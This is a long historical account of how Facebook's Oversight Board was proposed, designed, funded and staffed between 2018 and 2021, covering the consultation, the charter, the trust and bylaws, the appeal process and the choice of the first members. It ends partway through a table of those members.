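# How Facebook's Oversight Board was founded, 2018 to 2021

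## The proposal of 2018 and the worldwide consultation

The Oversight Board is a group of outside experts who decide whether Facebook was right to remove particular posts or leave them up. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, created the Board, pays for it through a trust and has promised to obey its rulings on individual posts. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder and chief executive, announced the plan in November 2018. The company published the Board's charter in September 2019 and named the first members in May 2020, and the Board issued its first five decisions in January 2021. Facebook had more than two billion users when the work began, and there was no modern model for letting outsiders overrule such a company on what its users could say.

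### Moderation before the Board

Content moderation means checking users' posts against a platform's rules and removing or restricting those that break them. American law gives platforms wide freedom in how they do this. The First Amendment restricts the government rather than private companies, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, shields platforms from most civil liability for what their users post.

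For years Facebook had hardly any rules for moderating posts. Kate Klonick, a law professor who had long access to the staff who designed the Board, describes in *The Facebook Oversight Board* (2020) a team of a few dozen people working from a one-page list of things to delete. They also took down whatever made them feel bad. Dave Willner, who joined in late 2008, and his supervisor Jud Hoffman replaced this approach with the Community Standards, which are the published rules on what users may post, and a secret manual of about 15,000 words on how to enforce them. They wanted rules based on what a moderator could see in a post, because a growing workforce in many countries could not rely on a shared gut feeling. The rules reflected the American ideas about free speech that both men had absorbed, although Facebook banned a good deal that the First Amendment would protect.

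In outline, the system they left behind used software to compare each new upload with a database of material already known to be forbidden. Users flagged other posts, which went into a queue for a human moderator and stayed up until the moderator reached a decision. If the moderator removed a post, its author received a notice. Until 2018, users could appeal the suspension of an account or the removal of a page, but not the removal of a post. To get a post restored after a mistaken removal, its author needed help from a friend at the company, an advocacy group or a journalist.

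In September 2016 Tom Egeland, a well-known Norwegian writer, posted "The Terror of War", Nick Ut's photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Facebook removed it, probably because it showed a naked child, and suspended his account. The newspaper *Aftenposten* printed a letter to Zuckerberg on its front page in support of Egeland, and within hours Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, admitted that the company did not always get it right. Peter Stern, a Facebook policy manager, told Klonick that the affair showed the company it needed new rules for images that it would normally ban but should allow because of their context.

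Critics blamed Facebook for the spread of foreign disinformation before the 2016 American presidential election and the Brexit referendum. In March 2018 the company acknowledged that Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm run from Britain, had improperly obtained the data of what turned out to be 87 million users. In Myanmar, mobs used Facebook's services to organize against the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority. Legislators in Washington, London and Brussels held hearings. In April 2018 Facebook published its internal enforcement rules and began to offer appeals on some removed posts, but this openness led to more criticism, because outsiders could now see how few people in Silicon Valley wrote the rules for everyone else.

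Of these problems, only the one involving the photograph was clearly the kind that an appeal over a single post could have fixed. Cambridge Analytica was a privacy failure, and the harm in Myanmar came largely from content Facebook had left up.

### From a memo to a promise

Facebook had tried to share power once before, in 2009, when it invited users to vote on its policies. In the first referendum, 0.32 percent of users took part, and the company quietly ended the scheme in 2012. Klonick (2021) reports in *Inside the Making of Facebook's Supreme Court*, a *New Yorker* article, that Zuckerberg had nonetheless been thinking for some years about a "legislative model" in which users would elect representatives.

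Groups outside Facebook were asking for something closer to a court. A group of academics and civil liberties organizations drew up the Santa Clara Principles, which set out first steps toward due process on platforms: publish figures on removals, tell users when and why a post is removed, and give them a meaningful appeal. For the longer term, the principles recommended that companies consider "independent external review processes". Article 19, a free-expression group, proposed a Social Media Council to serve the whole industry, so that no company would control the body that judged its decisions.

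The version that reached Zuckerberg came from Noah Feldman, a constitutional scholar at Harvard and a college friend of Sandberg's. Feldman told Klonick that he realized Facebook needed a Supreme Court while riding a bicycle in the hills near Sandberg's house, where he was staying in early 2018. In a memo that January, he argued that social media companies should build "quasi-legal systems" to weigh hard questions of speech. He wrote that their judges could cite the opinions of courts in different countries, and that real courts might one day cite theirs. He also pointed out, for readers uneasy about a private tribunal, that national legal systems had grown out of private courts run by prominent people or religious authorities. Sandberg passed the memo to Zuckerberg.

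Klonick found in her earlier study that the company was already working on the idea of outside review, so the bicycle ride may be too neat a beginning. Brent Harris, the consultant who would lead the Governance Team that designed and set up the Board, joined in the same month that Feldman wrote his memo. Feldman supplied the judicial form and access to the two people who could adopt it.

Zuckerberg raised the idea publicly in April 2018, when he told Ezra Klein of Vox that one could imagine a structure "almost like a Supreme Court", whose members did not work for Facebook and would make the final call on acceptable speech. Feldman spoke to the company's directors in November at Zuckerberg's invitation and felt he was not convincing anyone. Some directors doubted that such a body would do enough for the company's legitimacy, and others feared rulings that would hurt the business. Zuckerberg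 then stepped in, saying that deliberating over individual high-profile posts took up a huge share of his time and that experts might do it better. Facebook's ownership structure lets him act without the directors' agreement, and he soon ordered the project to go ahead.

On 15 November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg published "A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement", a post whose full text survives in correspondence released by the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020). He wrote that he had come to believe Facebook should not make so many important decisions about speech and safety alone. He said that within a year Facebook would create an independent body to which people could appeal, and whose decisions would be "transparent and binding". He argued that independence would keep too much power from concentrating in Facebook's teams, create accountability, and assure users that decisions served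 the community and not commercial interests.

Zuckerberg asked but did not answer how Facebook would choose the body's members, how they could be independent of the company and still committed to the body's principles, how people would petition it, and how it would choose cases from potentially millions of requests. He promised pilots in several regions in the first half of 2019 and a working body by the end of that year, a deadline Facebook missed.

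The post gave the new body only a few paragraphs near the end and spent far more on automated detection, which Zuckerberg called the most important improvement in enforcement. Of the content Facebook removed, he reported, its software now found 99 percent of the terrorist content, 96 percent of the nudity, but only 52 percent of the hate speech before any user reported it. In Myanmar, where he admitted that Facebook had been too slow, the figure for hate speech had risen from 13 to 63 percent in under a year. He also planned to train software to recognize posts that came close to breaking the rules and show them to fewer people.

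Facebook still relied on people for the subtler judgments. Its reviewers checked more than two million items a day, and for some types of content they got more than one in ten wrong. Even an error rate of one in a hundred would have meant some 20,000 mistakes a day. No panel of experts could correct that many one by one, so the Board could matter to most users only by changing the rules or the way Facebook applied them.

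### The argument over motive

No law required Facebook to do any of this, and observers disagreed from the start about why it did. The legal scholar Douek (2019) saw Zuckerberg introducing a check on his own rule over "Facebookistan". Klonick lists less flattering possible motives: a public relations exercise, a scapegoat for unpopular decisions, and a show of good faith to regulators who were threatening fines or a breakup. She suspects that most of these motives are financial. Facebook makes money by showing advertisements to people who keep coming back, and people who distrust the site may stop visiting.

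Critics were blunter. Free Press' *Facebook Oversight Board Comments* (2019), submitted by an American internet-advocacy group, said the plan seemed designed to "offload responsibility" onto part-time committee members. The group might have welcomed a body that could investigate Facebook's processes and publish its findings. Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, told Klonick that the Board would ward off regulation while letting the company outsource its controversies. By June 2020, the deadline had passed and the Board had not yet heard a case. Accountable Tech's *Move Slow and Fake Things* (2020) left readers to decide whether the Board was a well-meant project that had fallen short or a "bill of goods" to protect Facebook's growth.

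Comments by Facebook's own people give the scapegoat theory some support. Zuckerberg's case to his directors was partly that these decisions were a burden to him, and Klonick heard a director of policy joke about how many decisions the company would have to let the Board win "to make it legit". The theory that the Board was a shield against regulation fits less well, at least in its simple form, because Zuckerberg called for regulation in the same post. He seems to have been trying to steer regulation more than to prevent it. He wanted governments to set acceptable rates for each kind of harmful content and have companies report against them, and he warned against rules on how companies should do the work.

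Zuckerberg answered the charge when Klonick interviewed him in the summer of 2020. "I'm not setting this up to take pressure off me" or the company in the near term, he said. Over the long term, he said, a structure that people trusted could create legitimacy and real oversight. He saw no way for Facebook to ever stop making such judgments itself. He added that he would not run the company forever, and did not want to have to choose a successor for their moral outlook rather than their skill at building products.

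This denial is narrower than it first appears, since long-term legitimacy is very valuable to a company. But the motives are compatible. A Board that everyone thought Facebook controlled would absorb no blame and win no trust, so even a wholly self-interested Facebook had reason to give it some independence, and the dispute was over how much.

### Asking the world

Facebook began consulting small groups of experts in October 2018, before the announcement. The formal consultation opened on 28 January 2019, when Nick Clegg, Facebook's head of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, released a draft charter. In *Charting a Course for an Oversight Board for Content Decisions*, Clegg gave the company six months to settle what the draft left open and said he did not want to hear only from a hand-picked group of familiar experts. Facebook's *Draft Charter* (2019) consists of eleven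 questions, each with considerations and a suggested approach. The company called it "a starting point for discussion".

For the consultation, the Governance Team held two-day workshops in Singapore, Delhi, Nairobi, Mexico City, New York and Berlin between February and June, along with 22 smaller roundtables. More than 650 people from 88 countries attended the workshops, roundtables and town halls, including a town hall in Norman, Oklahoma. Staff spoke to about 250 others individually. An online questionnaire in 13 languages, run with help from the law firm Baker McKenzie, drew 1,206 responses, 138 of them with essays attached. Facebook also commissioned research on existing forms of oversight, from hospital review boards to international courts. The research concluded that every model involves trade-offs and that publishing reasons would be central to the Board's legitimacy.

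The staff worked out the workshop format by trial and error. The first workshop, in Singapore, had 38 participants from 15 Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Facebook meeting shows challenges ahead for proposed 'oversight board'* (2019). The organizers had prepared no presentation because they expected to hear what people thought of the Board, but the participants had come expecting to learn what it was. The staff rebuilt the program overnight around an introduction and group exercises, and kept that format for the other cities. The guests in Nairobi represented 18 countries of sub-Saharan Africa, according to Archibong's *Strengthening Safety and Encouraging Free Expression* (2019).

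Each table acted as a Board panel. Participants read a case on an iPad, voted on whether the post should stay up, debated it for a few hours with the Community Standards in front of them, and voted again. Facebook employees sat at the tables, partly to look for future Board members. For the cases, the company drew on some of its most difficult decisions. In one, a user had circulated a list of male academics accused of sexual misconduct, without proof, and Facebook had left it up because it drew attention to a wider problem. In another, a candidate for office had disparaged a passerby's gender identity in a livestream, and Facebook had put the passerby's safety ahead of the video's news value.

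Facebook asked participants in the consultation to sign nondisclosure agreements. Klonick reports that a few people in Singapore, Nairobi and New Delhi refused, in protest at the company's lack of transparency. In Berlin, someone seized the microphone and accused Facebook of killing democracy. "We had to learn to put on our body armor," said Zoe Darmé, who ran the consultation.

### "Kill All Men"

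One exercise best illustrates the difficulties the Board would face. In May 2019, in the basement of a New York hotel, a moderator showed 43 lawyers, academics and media experts a yearbook photograph of a smiling girl, with a cartoon thought bubble reading "Kill All Men". Facebook had removed the image under its hate speech rules, which forbid attacks on people for their sex or gender identity.

Many in the room found this simplistic. One woman said the picture was a joke and there had to be an exception for humor. Facebook already had one for cases where the user's intent was clear, but nobody could tell what this user had intended. People also worried that a broader exception would protect real hatred. Carmen Scurato of Free Press argued that rules on hate speech should take account of power, and that women have historically been the weaker party. The group voted to restore the picture,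 but no one knew how to turn that decision into a rule.

In New York, 60 percent voted to restore the post, compared with 40 percent in Nairobi. Darmé guessed that people in places with less rule of law, where a threat might be carried out, worry more about safety and less about free speech. Klonick thinks the full explanation is probably more complicated. The difference is weak evidence in any case, because each workshop had only around forty invited guests, so the gap was about eight votes, and neither group represented its city or continent.

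Still, both groups were divided, and their majorities reached opposite decisions under the same rules. Facebook had hoped the workshops would reveal shared beliefs about speech that a Board could build on. Any single worldwide ruling on this post would have gone against the majority in one group and a large minority in the other.

### What people asked for

On 27 June, Facebook (2019) published its report on the consultation. Participants largely agreed on a few points. They wanted a Board that neither Facebook nor governments could influence, with diverse members who included some of the company's critics. They wanted the Board to choose its own cases, and 76 percent of questionnaire respondents preferred that it spend more time on each case rather than make more decisions a year. Most thought members should be paid, and the most common suggestion for keeping Facebook's money from buying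 influence was a separate trust or foundation.

Agreement thinned out as the questions became more specific.

| Question | Facebook's draft | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| First members | Facebook chooses them; the Board chooses their successors | Concern about a choice by Facebook alone, but no agreed alternative |
| Size | Up to 40 | 34% for 21 to 40 members, 25% for 20 or fewer |
| Term | Three years, renewable once | 26% thought three years best |
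| Workload | Part-time | Some feared that full-time staff would take control; others that full-time posts would deter good candidates |
| Authorship | Panels give reasons without naming members | Split between transparency and members' safety |
| Past decisions | No clear rule | 66% thought it quite or extremely important to consider them |
| Changes to Facebook's rules | Board decisions influence policy; Facebook has the last word | 95% wanted the Board to recommend changes; some wanted its advice to bind |

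It was difficult to decide how to choose the first members. Participants at all six workshops suggested an outside selection committee to put some distance between Facebook and the Board. But Facebook would have to appoint the committee, and so would still be "picking the pickers". Some people supported elections among users or a lottery. Others thought that Facebook should simply choose the members itself and take the blame for its choices.

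Those consulted also disagreed about what the Board should base its decisions on. Human rights organizations, and participants at most of the events, wanted it to apply international human rights law, which would supply a common vocabulary and spare Facebook from inventing its own. Skeptics replied that states and tribunals interpret that law differently, and that it would not settle how a panel should weigh one user's safety against another's freedom to speak. Others wanted a short constitution of principles, ranked so that members would know which should prevail in a conflict. Many also hoped the Board would look at News Feed ranking, political advertising, privacy or artificial intelligence, but Facebook meant to confine it to content.

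The Board's power was the "most controversial issue by far", Darmé told Klonick. The 95 percent figure understates the dispute, because it measures support for the mildest option, a right to recommend. A joint statement by 27 civil society groups and individuals, republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, called for the Board to have a "meaningful role" in developing and changing policy, and to write its own rules of operation. Some people wanted it to write all of Facebook's policies. The Governance Team tested this in a simulation, but according to Darmé the participants never produced a policy. Employees worried instead that the Board would have too much power, and Klonick heard them ask one another what would happen if it abolished the News Feed.

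The consultation is limited evidence of public opinion, because Facebook invited the workshop guests and the questionnaire respondents chose to take part. Facebook's *Public Consultation* (2019), a preview of the questionnaire, began by explaining why the company should not make so many decisions alone and announcing that it was establishing a Board to help. The questions that followed dealt with the draft charter, so the answers could help Facebook design a Board but were a poor guide to whether people wanted one. One critic quoted in the company's own report found the process neither iterative nor transparent enough to give the Board any legitimacy.

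The report did at least put the requests on record. In the Lawfare article *Facebook Releases an Update on Its Oversight Board*, Douek and Klonick (2019) complained that its almost 250 pages contained many questions and few answers. But they also saw a practical use for it, since everyone could tell if Facebook went against what most people had asked for. Facebook gave its answers that September in the final charter. *Capturing Feedback* (2019), a chart Facebook released with the charter, set out the feedback on each point and the reasons for the company's choice.

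## The charter, the trust and the bylaws

Facebook put the Board's rules into three documents and released them over about four months. The nine-page charter, published on 17 September 2019, describes the Board's powers in general terms. The trust agreement, dated 16 October and released that December, covers the Board's funding. The 46-page bylaws, which Facebook proposed on 28 January 2020, set out its procedures. Klonick, who watched the drafting, writes that the charter was vague on purpose. The Governance Team and its superiors were still arguing over which cases the Board should hear, and they left many of these questions to the bylaws. An early outside assessment, Just Security's *Evaluating Facebook’s New Oversight Board for Content Moderation*, called the charter a promising start but necessarily an outline.

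Civil society groups had asked for the Board to write its own operating rules. Brent Harris explained on a press call, transcribed in Facebook's *Oversight Board for Content Decisions* (2020), why Facebook had not waited for the Board to do so. He said that the bylaws described a working relationship between the company and the Board, and that it would be unfair to make the members spend their first months drafting procedure. The members would still have to adopt the text.

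### Paying for the Board

Facebook funded the Board with an irrevocable grant of $130 million, which it expected to last for two three-year terms. Annual funding would have allowed the company to respond to an unwelcome ruling by cutting the next budget. An endowment large enough for the Board to live on the returns would have removed that threat permanently, but it would also have committed Facebook to a body that had not yet decided a case. Heather Moore of the Governance Team said on the call that the company would study two or three years of reports from the trust before discussing an endowment internally.

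The grant comes to nearly $22 million a year. Moore expected it to pay for 30 to 40 full-time staff in Britain and the United States, up to 40 part-time members, and a network of outside experts. Harris (2019) wrote in *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* that Facebook intended to keep funding the Board afterwards. But the agreement, Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019), creates no general duty to do so.

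An ordinary private trust exists for the benefit of particular people, who can go to court if the trustees misuse the money. Delaware also permits trusts that have no such beneficiaries and serve a purpose instead, even one that is not charitable. Business Law Today (2019) explained that Delaware law appealed to Facebook because it lets the founder of a trust divide the work among several trustees and tailor their duties to the purpose. The purpose of Facebook's trust is to fund and protect the Board. The trust owns a company, Oversight Board LLC, which employs the staff and signs contracts with the members, so none of them is on Facebook's payroll. If the trustees decide that the trust can no longer serve its purpose, the remaining money goes to organizations that protect free expression, so Facebook cannot get it back by letting the Board fail.

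Facebook kept a good deal of control over the trustees. It appoints all of them: between three and eleven individuals, each paid $200,000 a year, and a corporate trustee, Brown Brothers Harriman, which holds the assets and keeps the accounts. Individual trustees serve for five years. At the end of each term, Facebook has six months to make a trustee resign without giving a reason, and it could do this to the first trustee after one year. During a term, it can dismiss a trustee only over a formal accusation of serious misconduct or crime. The trustees need Facebook's consent to amend the agreement. They also need it to move the money out of a government money market fund, so they cannot choose on their own to build an endowment by investing for growth. Under Facebook's *Oversight Board Third Deed of Amendment* (2020), the company also picks the trustees' chairperson.

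Ranking Digital Rights, a group that assesses technology companies on human rights, welcomed the trust but saw a remaining risk of bias because Facebook alone could choose the trustees. A trustee who wants another term has a reason to keep the company happy. But trustees take no part in cases. They approve the annual budget, formally appoint new members, and can remove a member only for breaking the code of conduct. Trustees too close to Facebook could weaken the Board over several years, though they could not reverse a ruling.

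### What Facebook must obey

Facebook's *Oversight Board Charter* (2019) requires the company to carry out the Board's decision in each case promptly unless doing so could break the law. Each decision covers one post, but if Facebook finds "identical content with parallel context", it will consider whether applying the ruling there too is technically and operationally feasible. Requiring parallel context makes sense because the same photograph can illustrate a news report in one post and celebrate a killing in another, and software that treated every copy alike would make new mistakes. But Facebook decides which contexts are parallel and what is feasible.

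The Board can also attach policy recommendations to a ruling, or give advice when Facebook asks for it, but neither binds the company. In *Preparing the Way Forward for Facebook’s Oversight Board*, Harris (2020) promised a public response within 30 days and said that proposals for substantial changes would go through Facebook's usual policymaking process.

Klonick, drawing on Evelyn Douek's analysis of the charter, calls this arrangement a weak form of review. The term comes from constitutional law. When the American Supreme Court strikes down a statute, Congress cannot restore it by an ordinary vote. British judges, by contrast, can only declare that an act of Parliament is incompatible with human rights, and the act stays in force until Parliament changes it. The declaration still has some power, because ministers who leave the law alone have to defend that choice in public. Facebook similarly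 has to explain why when it rejects a recommendation. The comparison makes Facebook look slightly more accountable than it is, since a parliament that ignores its judges must eventually face the voters, and Zuckerberg faces no election by Facebook's users.

Even the Board's binding decisions depend largely on publicity for their enforcement. Danielle Abril of Fortune asked on the press call who would hold Facebook to them. Moore replied that the company would have to announce how it had carried out each decision, and that the Board could report every year on how quickly Facebook had done so. She mentioned no court or regulator. In the trust agreement, Facebook says only that it and its platforms "intend to follow" the Board's decisions on content, wording that a user would probably struggle to enforce.

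### Which posts the Board can hear

The charter gave the right of appeal both to the person who posted something and to anyone who had reported it, which seemed to cover decisions to leave content up as well as decisions to remove it. But the bylaws at first allowed appeals only against removals, and only of individual items such as posts, photos, videos and comments. Appeals against decisions to leave content up would come "in the future", along with appeals over groups, pages and advertisements, and over posts that outside fact-checkers had rated false.

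Fay Johnson, the product manager, gave several reasons on the call. Facebook's existing appeals system worked that way, and wrongful removals did particular harm to free expression. A leave-up appeal also concerns someone else's post, so the company had to find a way to involve the author and protect both people's privacy. She thought having some published Board decisions to read first would help users on both sides.

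Douek (2020), in *Facebook's Oversight Board Bylaws*, compared the result to a tennis match in which players can ask for a video review only when the umpire calls a ball out. Such a rule produces longer rallies, which suits broadcasters and advertisers, but it leaves balls wrongly called in uncorrected. Several of Facebook's most criticized decisions had been to leave content up. Her examples were hate speech in Myanmar, Facebook's years of hosting the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones, and a 2019 video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, altered to make her appear drunk.

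Johnson's practical point is somewhat persuasive, because a leave-up appeal involves two users with opposing interests. Douek took her other argument, about free expression, as an open admission that Facebook preferred to err on the side of leaving posts up. When a reporter from *Le Monde* pressed the matter, Moore promised that leave-up appeals would be a "fast follow". Douek pointed out that the bylaws contained no deadline for widening the scope and no duty to report on progress.

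She was more worried about ranking, in which Facebook's software decides how prominently to show each post. An attachment to the charter had suggested that the Board might one day review decisions to show a post to fewer people, but the bylaws left this out. Facebook could therefore keep a hard case away from the Board by making the post less prominent instead of removing it. Ranking Digital Rights objected more broadly that the bylaws did too little to address the part algorithms play in spreading harmful speech. The Board could restore or remove individual posts, but it could not order Facebook to change the system that spread them.

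Facebook generally answered that the scope would grow. Harris called the Board "dynamic", and Johnson noted that from the first day the company could refer questions about advertisements, groups and pages. The Board could therefore consider those subjects only when Facebook referred them.

The Board also may not take a case if its decision could expose Facebook, the staff or the members to criminal liability or government penalties. Thomas Streinz of New York University asked who would decide when that was so. Moore said Facebook had drawn the exception tightly and that the Board could not have more legal authority than the company had, but she did not say who would decide. The question was timely because Instagram had just removed posts supporting Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general whom the United States had killed that month, citing American sanctions. Moore said users would be able to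 appeal removals for "praise and support", which Douek read as an apparent retreat from the exception.

### One appeal from start to finish

Suppose Facebook removes a woman's photograph and rejects her appeal. If she still has an active account, she has 15 days to take the case to the Board through its website. She explains why she posted the picture, why she thinks Facebook was wrong, why the Board should hear her case and how the decision could affect other people.

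The Board's staff sort the appeals by criteria set by a committee of members, and the committee picks cases by majority vote. It looks for those most likely to guide Facebook's later decisions, so a plain mistake that affects only one user is unlikely to be chosen. Committee members serve for three months at a time. Douek feared that this quick turnover would disrupt the Board's strategy, which depends heavily on the cases it takes.

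If the committee chooses a user's case, it goes to a panel. Under the October 2022 bylaws, published by the Oversight Board, the panel has five members. Four are drawn at random from the whole Board, and the fifth is drawn at random from members from the region the post mainly affects.

The Governance Team argued for months about that regional seat. According to Klonick, Moore asked at a meeting in June 2019, "What do we mean by local?" and observed that one American could not represent all of the United States. Others thought finding a regional member would slow urgent cases. The group seemed to drop the idea but had revived it by August because people in the consultation had asked for it so often. The team made it workable by defining regions very broadly. The bylaws divide the world into seven, and one runs from Central to South Asia, so a member from the right region may know little about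 the country in question.

The panel works from written material: the woman's statement, Facebook's history of the case and its reasons for the removal, and any research the panel requests from outside experts. It can ask Facebook for more information, such as how many people saw the post or whether similar ones exist. Facebook can refuse for technical, legal or privacy reasons, or if it considers the information not reasonably required. Douek expected disputes over what was reasonably required. She also regretted that outside groups could submit arguments only if the Board invited them, since the members might not know whom to ask.

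The panel meets in private and tries to agree. If it cannot, a majority decides, and the written decision can include the minority's reasons without naming its members. The draft then goes to the whole Board, where a majority can send the case to a new panel. Once the Board publishes the decision, Facebook has seven days to restore the photograph. Johnson said the company needed the time to notify users and look for matching copies.

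The original bylaws allowed 90 days for all this, counted from Facebook's last refusal and including the final seven days. If a user took the full 15 days to appeal, the Board had 68 days left to select the case, study it, vote and perhaps start again. Abril objected that any post would be stale by then, and Moore answered that 90 days was a maximum. Douek thought the limit was too long for the internet, where "justice delayed is virality denied", and possibly too short for questions that have troubled constitutional courts for generations. She wanted deadlines that varied with the case.

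The Board soon loosened the 90-day limit. Lawfare's collection of Board documents records that from March 2021 the 90 days began only when a panel received the case, and from November 2021 only when the Board announced that it had chosen the case. The November change also gave the Board up to 90 days to choose. A successful appeal could now take about six months, twice as long as originally promised.

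Cases that Facebook refers follow a slightly different route. An ordinary referral should be significant, meaning that it has serious effects or matters to public debate, and difficult, meaning that there are strong arguments on each side. The Board can turn it down. Douek noted that without that freedom, Facebook could fill the Board's time with its own cases and crowd out users. But the Board must accept an expedited referral, which is for posts that could have urgent consequences offline, and decide it within 30 days. In the meantime, Facebook can do as it thinks best with the post.

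### The standards for a decision

A panel asks whether Facebook's decision was consistent with its Community Standards and Values. The panel can recommend changing a rule but cannot strike it down. Under the charter, the Board must also pay particular attention to the effect of removing content "in light of human rights norms protecting free expression".

That sentence was a gain for the human rights organizations, because the draft charter had not mentioned such norms. Ranking Digital Rights acknowledged the progress but complained that the wording covered only one right among many. The wording is also one-sided in the same way as the first appeals. Panels have an explicit instruction to consider how a removal affects the speaker, but none to consider how a post left online affects the safety or privacy of the person it attacks. Panels can still weigh safety and privacy because both are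 among Facebook's Values, but they then rely on the company's principles and not on international law.

The drafters also debated how far earlier rulings should bind the Board. Some feared that strict precedent would restrict it too much, while others thought that users would be treated inconsistently without any precedent. They compromised by making past decisions "highly persuasive" when the facts and the rules are substantially similar.

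### Who can change the rules

Harris's statement on the press call that the Board could amend the bylaws "without input from Facebook" is true of only some of them. The October 2022 edition divides the power to amend them as follows.

| Rules | Who can change them |
|---|---|
| The charter | A majority of the individual trustees, a majority of the Board, and Facebook, all in agreement |
| Bylaws on members, staff and public reports | Two-thirds of the Board |
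| Bylaws on how the Board reviews cases | Two-thirds of the Board, with Facebook's agreement |
| Bylaws on Facebook's duties | Facebook, after consulting the Board and trustees; it needs two-thirds of the Board to take away a power already granted |
| Bylaws on users' appeals | Facebook, after consulting the Board and trustees |
| Bylaws on the trust | The individual trustees, with the consent of Facebook and the corporate trustee |

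The Board thus manages its own internal affairs, while Facebook controls who may appeal and about what. The protection for powers already granted makes the Board's scope easier to widen than to narrow. Amendments that either side makes alone may not contradict the charter, but Douek found nothing in the documents about who decides what the charter means. She looked forward to the Board's own *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case in which the American Supreme Court claimed the power to overrule Congress on the constitution. Until then, she thought, the scheme would work only if everyone acted in good faith.

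### Later changes

The promised "fast follow" came more than fourteen months after the bylaws were published. On 13 April 2021, Facebook began letting users ask the Board to remove other people's posts (De Chant, 2021, *Facebook users can now petition company's oversight board to remove content*). By then the Board had issued its first decisions, as Johnson had wanted.

In July 2022, with more than three years of the original funding period left, the Oversight Board announced that Meta would give the trust another $150 million, again irrevocably. Stephen Neal, who chaired the trustees, called the commitment "a vote of confidence" in the Board's work. Meta could still decline to provide further funding, a risk that an endowment would have removed. The trust agreement as it stood in December 2025 (Oversight Board, 2025) also allows the trustees to support oversight of other companies' platforms,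 but they still need Meta's consent to amend the agreement.

The Board's scope widened more slowly beyond individual posts. The October 2022 bylaws still listed users' appeals over groups, pages, profiles and advertisements as something for the future. The Board ruled on account bans in 2026, six years after Facebook published the first bylaws.

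## Choosing the first members and preparing them for cases

The charter that Facebook published in September 2019 set out the Board's powers, but the Board had no members yet. If Facebook chose the members, people would suspect that they answered to Facebook, and would suspect the same of any committee Facebook appointed to choose them.

### Who picks the judges

Facebook's draft charter had left the choice of the first members to the company alone. Facebook's *Oversight Board Consultation Report* (2019) listed alternatives, including having a committee choose the members, letting civil society groups choose some of them, asking governments to comment on the candidates, and publishing a list of applicants for anyone to criticize.

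A public vote would have taken the choice of members away from Facebook. The Governance Team thought a vote would be impractical across so many languages and cultures, and unlikely to produce a good result. Klonick cites the 2016 British poll to name a research ship, in which Boaty McBoatface won. The tiny turnout in Facebook's own referendum had already shown how few people might decide the outcome.

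That left self-selection, in which a few first members would choose the rest without Facebook's involvement. An adviser suggested this at a meeting with the Governance Team in August 2019. Lauren Rivera, a professor at Northwestern's business school who studies hiring by elite firms, warned against it. She said research showed that when a group selects its own members without guidance, "they just pick more people that look like them". The other experts in the room then illustrated her point. According to Klonick, the journalists wanted a Board made up mostly of journalists, the international human rights lawyers wanted only international human rights lawyers, and the information scientists would take "anyone but lawyers".

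Facebook settled on a compromise. It would choose the co-chairs and then choose the other members jointly with them. The trustees would formally appoint everyone. Facebook said this avoided "the recurring problem of selecting a board to select a board". Zuckerberg told Congress in October 2019 that the co-chairs would nominate people and "we will jointly agree on them", which gave each side a veto.

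The compromise partly addressed Rivera's warning about groups choosing members without guidance, because Facebook published criteria and took part in the selection. But Facebook's involvement also made the Board look dependent on the company. Ranking Digital Rights objected that Facebook alone would select the first officers, and those officers then helped select the other members.

Facebook was supposed to stop taking part in choosing members once the Board had about 40. Klonick reports that the Governance Team had imagined a largely independent search as soon as the Board launched, but delays and the difficulty of finding members kept the company involved. The Board's slow growth then prolonged Facebook's role. When three members joined in May 2022, Harris (2022) wrote in *Introducing New Members of the Oversight Board* that Meta had still selected them "together with the board".

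### Terms and removal

Because Facebook had so much influence over who joined the board, the members' independence depended heavily on their job security once appointed. American presidents choose federal judges, but the judges can rule against the presidents who chose them without losing their jobs.

The draft charter offered three-year terms, renewable once, and would have let Facebook remove a member for violating the terms of appointment. The final charter allows up to three terms, or nine years in all, because Facebook wanted to keep experienced people. It staggered the appointments so that new members would keep arriving. Only the trustees can remove a member, and they can do so for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content. The Oversight Board's February 2023 bylaws also require two-thirds of the other members to vote for a removal. The trustees automatically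 approve another term for anyone who has fulfilled the contract and wants to stay, so members have little reason to seek their favor.

According to Just Security's analysis of the bylaws, which Accountable Tech quoted, one weak point was that the trustees could amend the rules on their own role in appointing and removing members without the Board's consent. They needed only the consent of Facebook and the corporate trustee. They could not use this power to punish members for a ruling, because the charter forbids that and takes precedence over the bylaws.

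### The search

Harris (2019), in *Oversight Board Membership Selection Process*, wrote that consultants and executive search firms looked for candidates, and that the law firm Baker McKenzie helped set up a website where anyone could recommend one. Another firm, Jenner & Block, screened for conflicts of interest. Facebook ruled out its current and former employees and their partners, its significant shareholders, serving government officials, lobbyists for governments and senior party figures. A recruiting firm, Heidrick & Struggles, helped with interviews, which followed a written guide. Facebook then reviewed the mix of candidates by region, gender, politics, religion and profession, and said it wanted some "constructive critics" of the company.

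The website received thousands of nominations. Facebook's employees had also been looking for candidates at the consultation workshops. They noted who listened, who had insight into a case and how people dealt with hostile opinions. They also looked for people willing to change their minds, which they judged partly by comparing the votes before and after each discussion. Harris called the consultation "maybe Facebook's first true global recruiting process". Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor who attended the New York workshop, told Klonick that the company never called him.

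This method suited a body that would decide cases in groups of five, but it favored agreeable people. Fariba Yassaee, who oversaw the search, said that members had to be "team players". Kara Swisher, a technology journalist and frequent critic of Facebook, nominated herself in *The New York Times* to be "judge and jury over Mark Zuckerberg", but the company did not select her.

The search for members took much longer than Facebook had promised. In September 2019 the company planned to fill the first 11 seats by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Facebook unveils charter for its global content oversight board* (2019). Eleven was the charter's minimum, enough for two panels of five. On 12 December, Facebook said it would miss that date because it wanted more time to consider the candidates people kept suggesting. The target moved to January, then March, then May. The pandemic may have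 slowed the last stage, but it began after Facebook had already missed its first deadline.

### The first twenty

On 6 May 2020 the Board introduced its first 20 members (listed in Culliford, 2020), including four co-chairs. The members came from all seven regions in the bylaws.

| Region | Members |
|---|---|
| United States and Canada | Jamal Greene (co-chair), law professor; Michael McConnell (co-chair), law professor and former federal judge; Evelyn Aswad, law professor and former State Department official; Pamela Karlan, law professor; John Samples, vice president of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank |
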